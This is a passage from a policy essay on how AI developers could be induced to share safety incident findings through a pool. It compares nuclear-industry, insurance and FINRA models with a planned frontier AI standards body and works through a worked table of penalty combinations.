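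AI companies would find this harder to copy. When INPO started, most nuclear operators were regulated utilities with their own territories, so sharing lessons didn't help one company take another's customers. They also knew that a second serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, a shared risk reflected in the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers share some of that risk, but they compete for the same customers.

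Insurance may be the easiest part to borrow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident reports. An insurer that relied on a pool's data would have good reason to charge a developer more for withholding its findings. The higher premium would act like a fine scaled to the danger, though it would have little effect on a developer rich enough to go without insurance.

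### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has a more drastic power. It oversees American brokerage firms, which buy and sell investments for customers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry funds FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. An expelled firm must therefore stop doing business with the public. It can't join a rival association or build a substitute, so its outside option in the sharing condition is worth almost nothing.

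FINRA uses this power against firms that withhold information. It can demand documents and testimony from any member, and it can suspend a firm that doesn't respond. If the firm doesn't ask FINRA to end the suspension within three months, FINRA expels it automatically. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on competitors being willing to carry out a threat. But it works only for information that FINRA knows to ask for.

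A developer excluded from a pool continues to sell its models, which may become less safe without the pool's warnings. Barring the developer from the market would stop it from putting customers at risk, but those customers would lose a product they may depend on. Regulators would probably hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the threat would be believable only for very serious concealment.

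FINRA's power to expel firms depends on the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably can't put a company out of business without such a review.

Congress is considering giving the government a similar power over AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power could also ask whether the developer had reported its past incidents. None of the three proposals had become law by early December. Most of the measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the SAFE exchange), would take effect only after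 18 months.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

FINRA is also the model for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. It would test the most powerful AI systems before their release, and the industry would provide most of its funding. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

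Later that month The Information reported that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not get enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

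*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of that reporting by 李, gives the fullest public account of the plan. The authority would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing before release, set out how laboratories should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would test models itself, since the government's CAISI already does some of this. The group didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first, but could add them later if their models became capable enough.

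Stan notes that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers. They don't appear to have launched the authority or published its rules by early December.

Without a law behind it, the authority would lack FINRA's power, because no developer would have to join and an expelled one could keep selling its models. The authority would also face the antitrust risks of any group of competitors that punishes a rival. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

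Its rules on incident reports could still be useful, because a common definition of a reportable incident would make it easier for a pool to show that a member had withheld one. Certified auditors might also discover unreported incidents. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the White House began to require that these auditors be certified by the authority, the authority would gain some of the government backing it now lacks.

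### Combining the instruments

The table uses the example from the sharing condition to show how these instruments work together. It gives the highest sharing cost that two firms would accept, one with a poor outside option (4) and the other with a good one (9). As before, access to the pool is worth 10, the chance of detection is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Both members and non-members pay a fine of 10, due in the following period, for each withheld finding that comes to light. Legal protection halves the sharing cost. The deposit, which Kolt and colleagues suggest, is money that a member loses if the pool excludes it.

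| Instruments | Poor outside option | Good outside option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal protection alone | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusion alone | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Exclusion and a deposit of 10 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Fine alone | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exclusion and legal protection | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Exclusion and the fine | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Exclusion, the fine and legal protection | 18.8 | 10.6 |

In this example, legal protection alone achieves nothing, because a selfish firm will stay quiet if sharing still costs it anything. Combined with a penalty, legal protection doubles the maximum cost at which the firm will share a finding.

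The deposit makes withholding more expensive for members, but a firm with a good outside option may not join. It gains only 1 per period from the pool, so if sharing costs more than that, it will stay out and won't pay the deposit. Only the fine makes a large difference to this firm.

However, the fine's effect depends heavily on detection. If the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the highest sharing cost that the fine alone can overcome falls from 4.5 to 0.9. At that lower chance, exclusion alone works better than the fine for the firm with a poor outside option, which would still share at a cost of up to 2.8.

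This suggests using different measures for different types of finding. Serious incidents often leave victims or other evidence, so a legal duty to report them, backed by large fines, is suitable. Such a duty also covers the developers that exclusion is least likely to deter. Firms lose little by sharing routine jailbreaks and attack reports, and a pool with a contribution rule can handle those. Reports of near misses need legal protection most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and discusses how both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can be useful.

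A government could also limit the legal safe harbour to developers that report incidents promptly and send the lessons to a pool. Exclusion would then take away legal protection as well as information. If that protection were worth 2 per period, the highest sharing cost at which the threat of exclusion alone would get a firm to share would rise from 4.9 to 6.5 for the firm with a poor outside option and from 0.8 to 2.5 for the firm with a better one. The government would have to ensure that more than one pool qualified, or that the pool admitted any developer on fair terms. Otherwise the pool's members could decide which of their competitors received legal protection.

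The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing and incident reporting as channels that can reinforce each other. They can only do so if a firm can use one without fearing the other. Developers could report serious incidents directly to the regulator, while the pool kept routine findings confidential, even from the regulator. The regulator would still need to know whether a developer qualified for the safe harbour, but the pool could confirm that the developer had shared its lessons without giving the regulator the reports.
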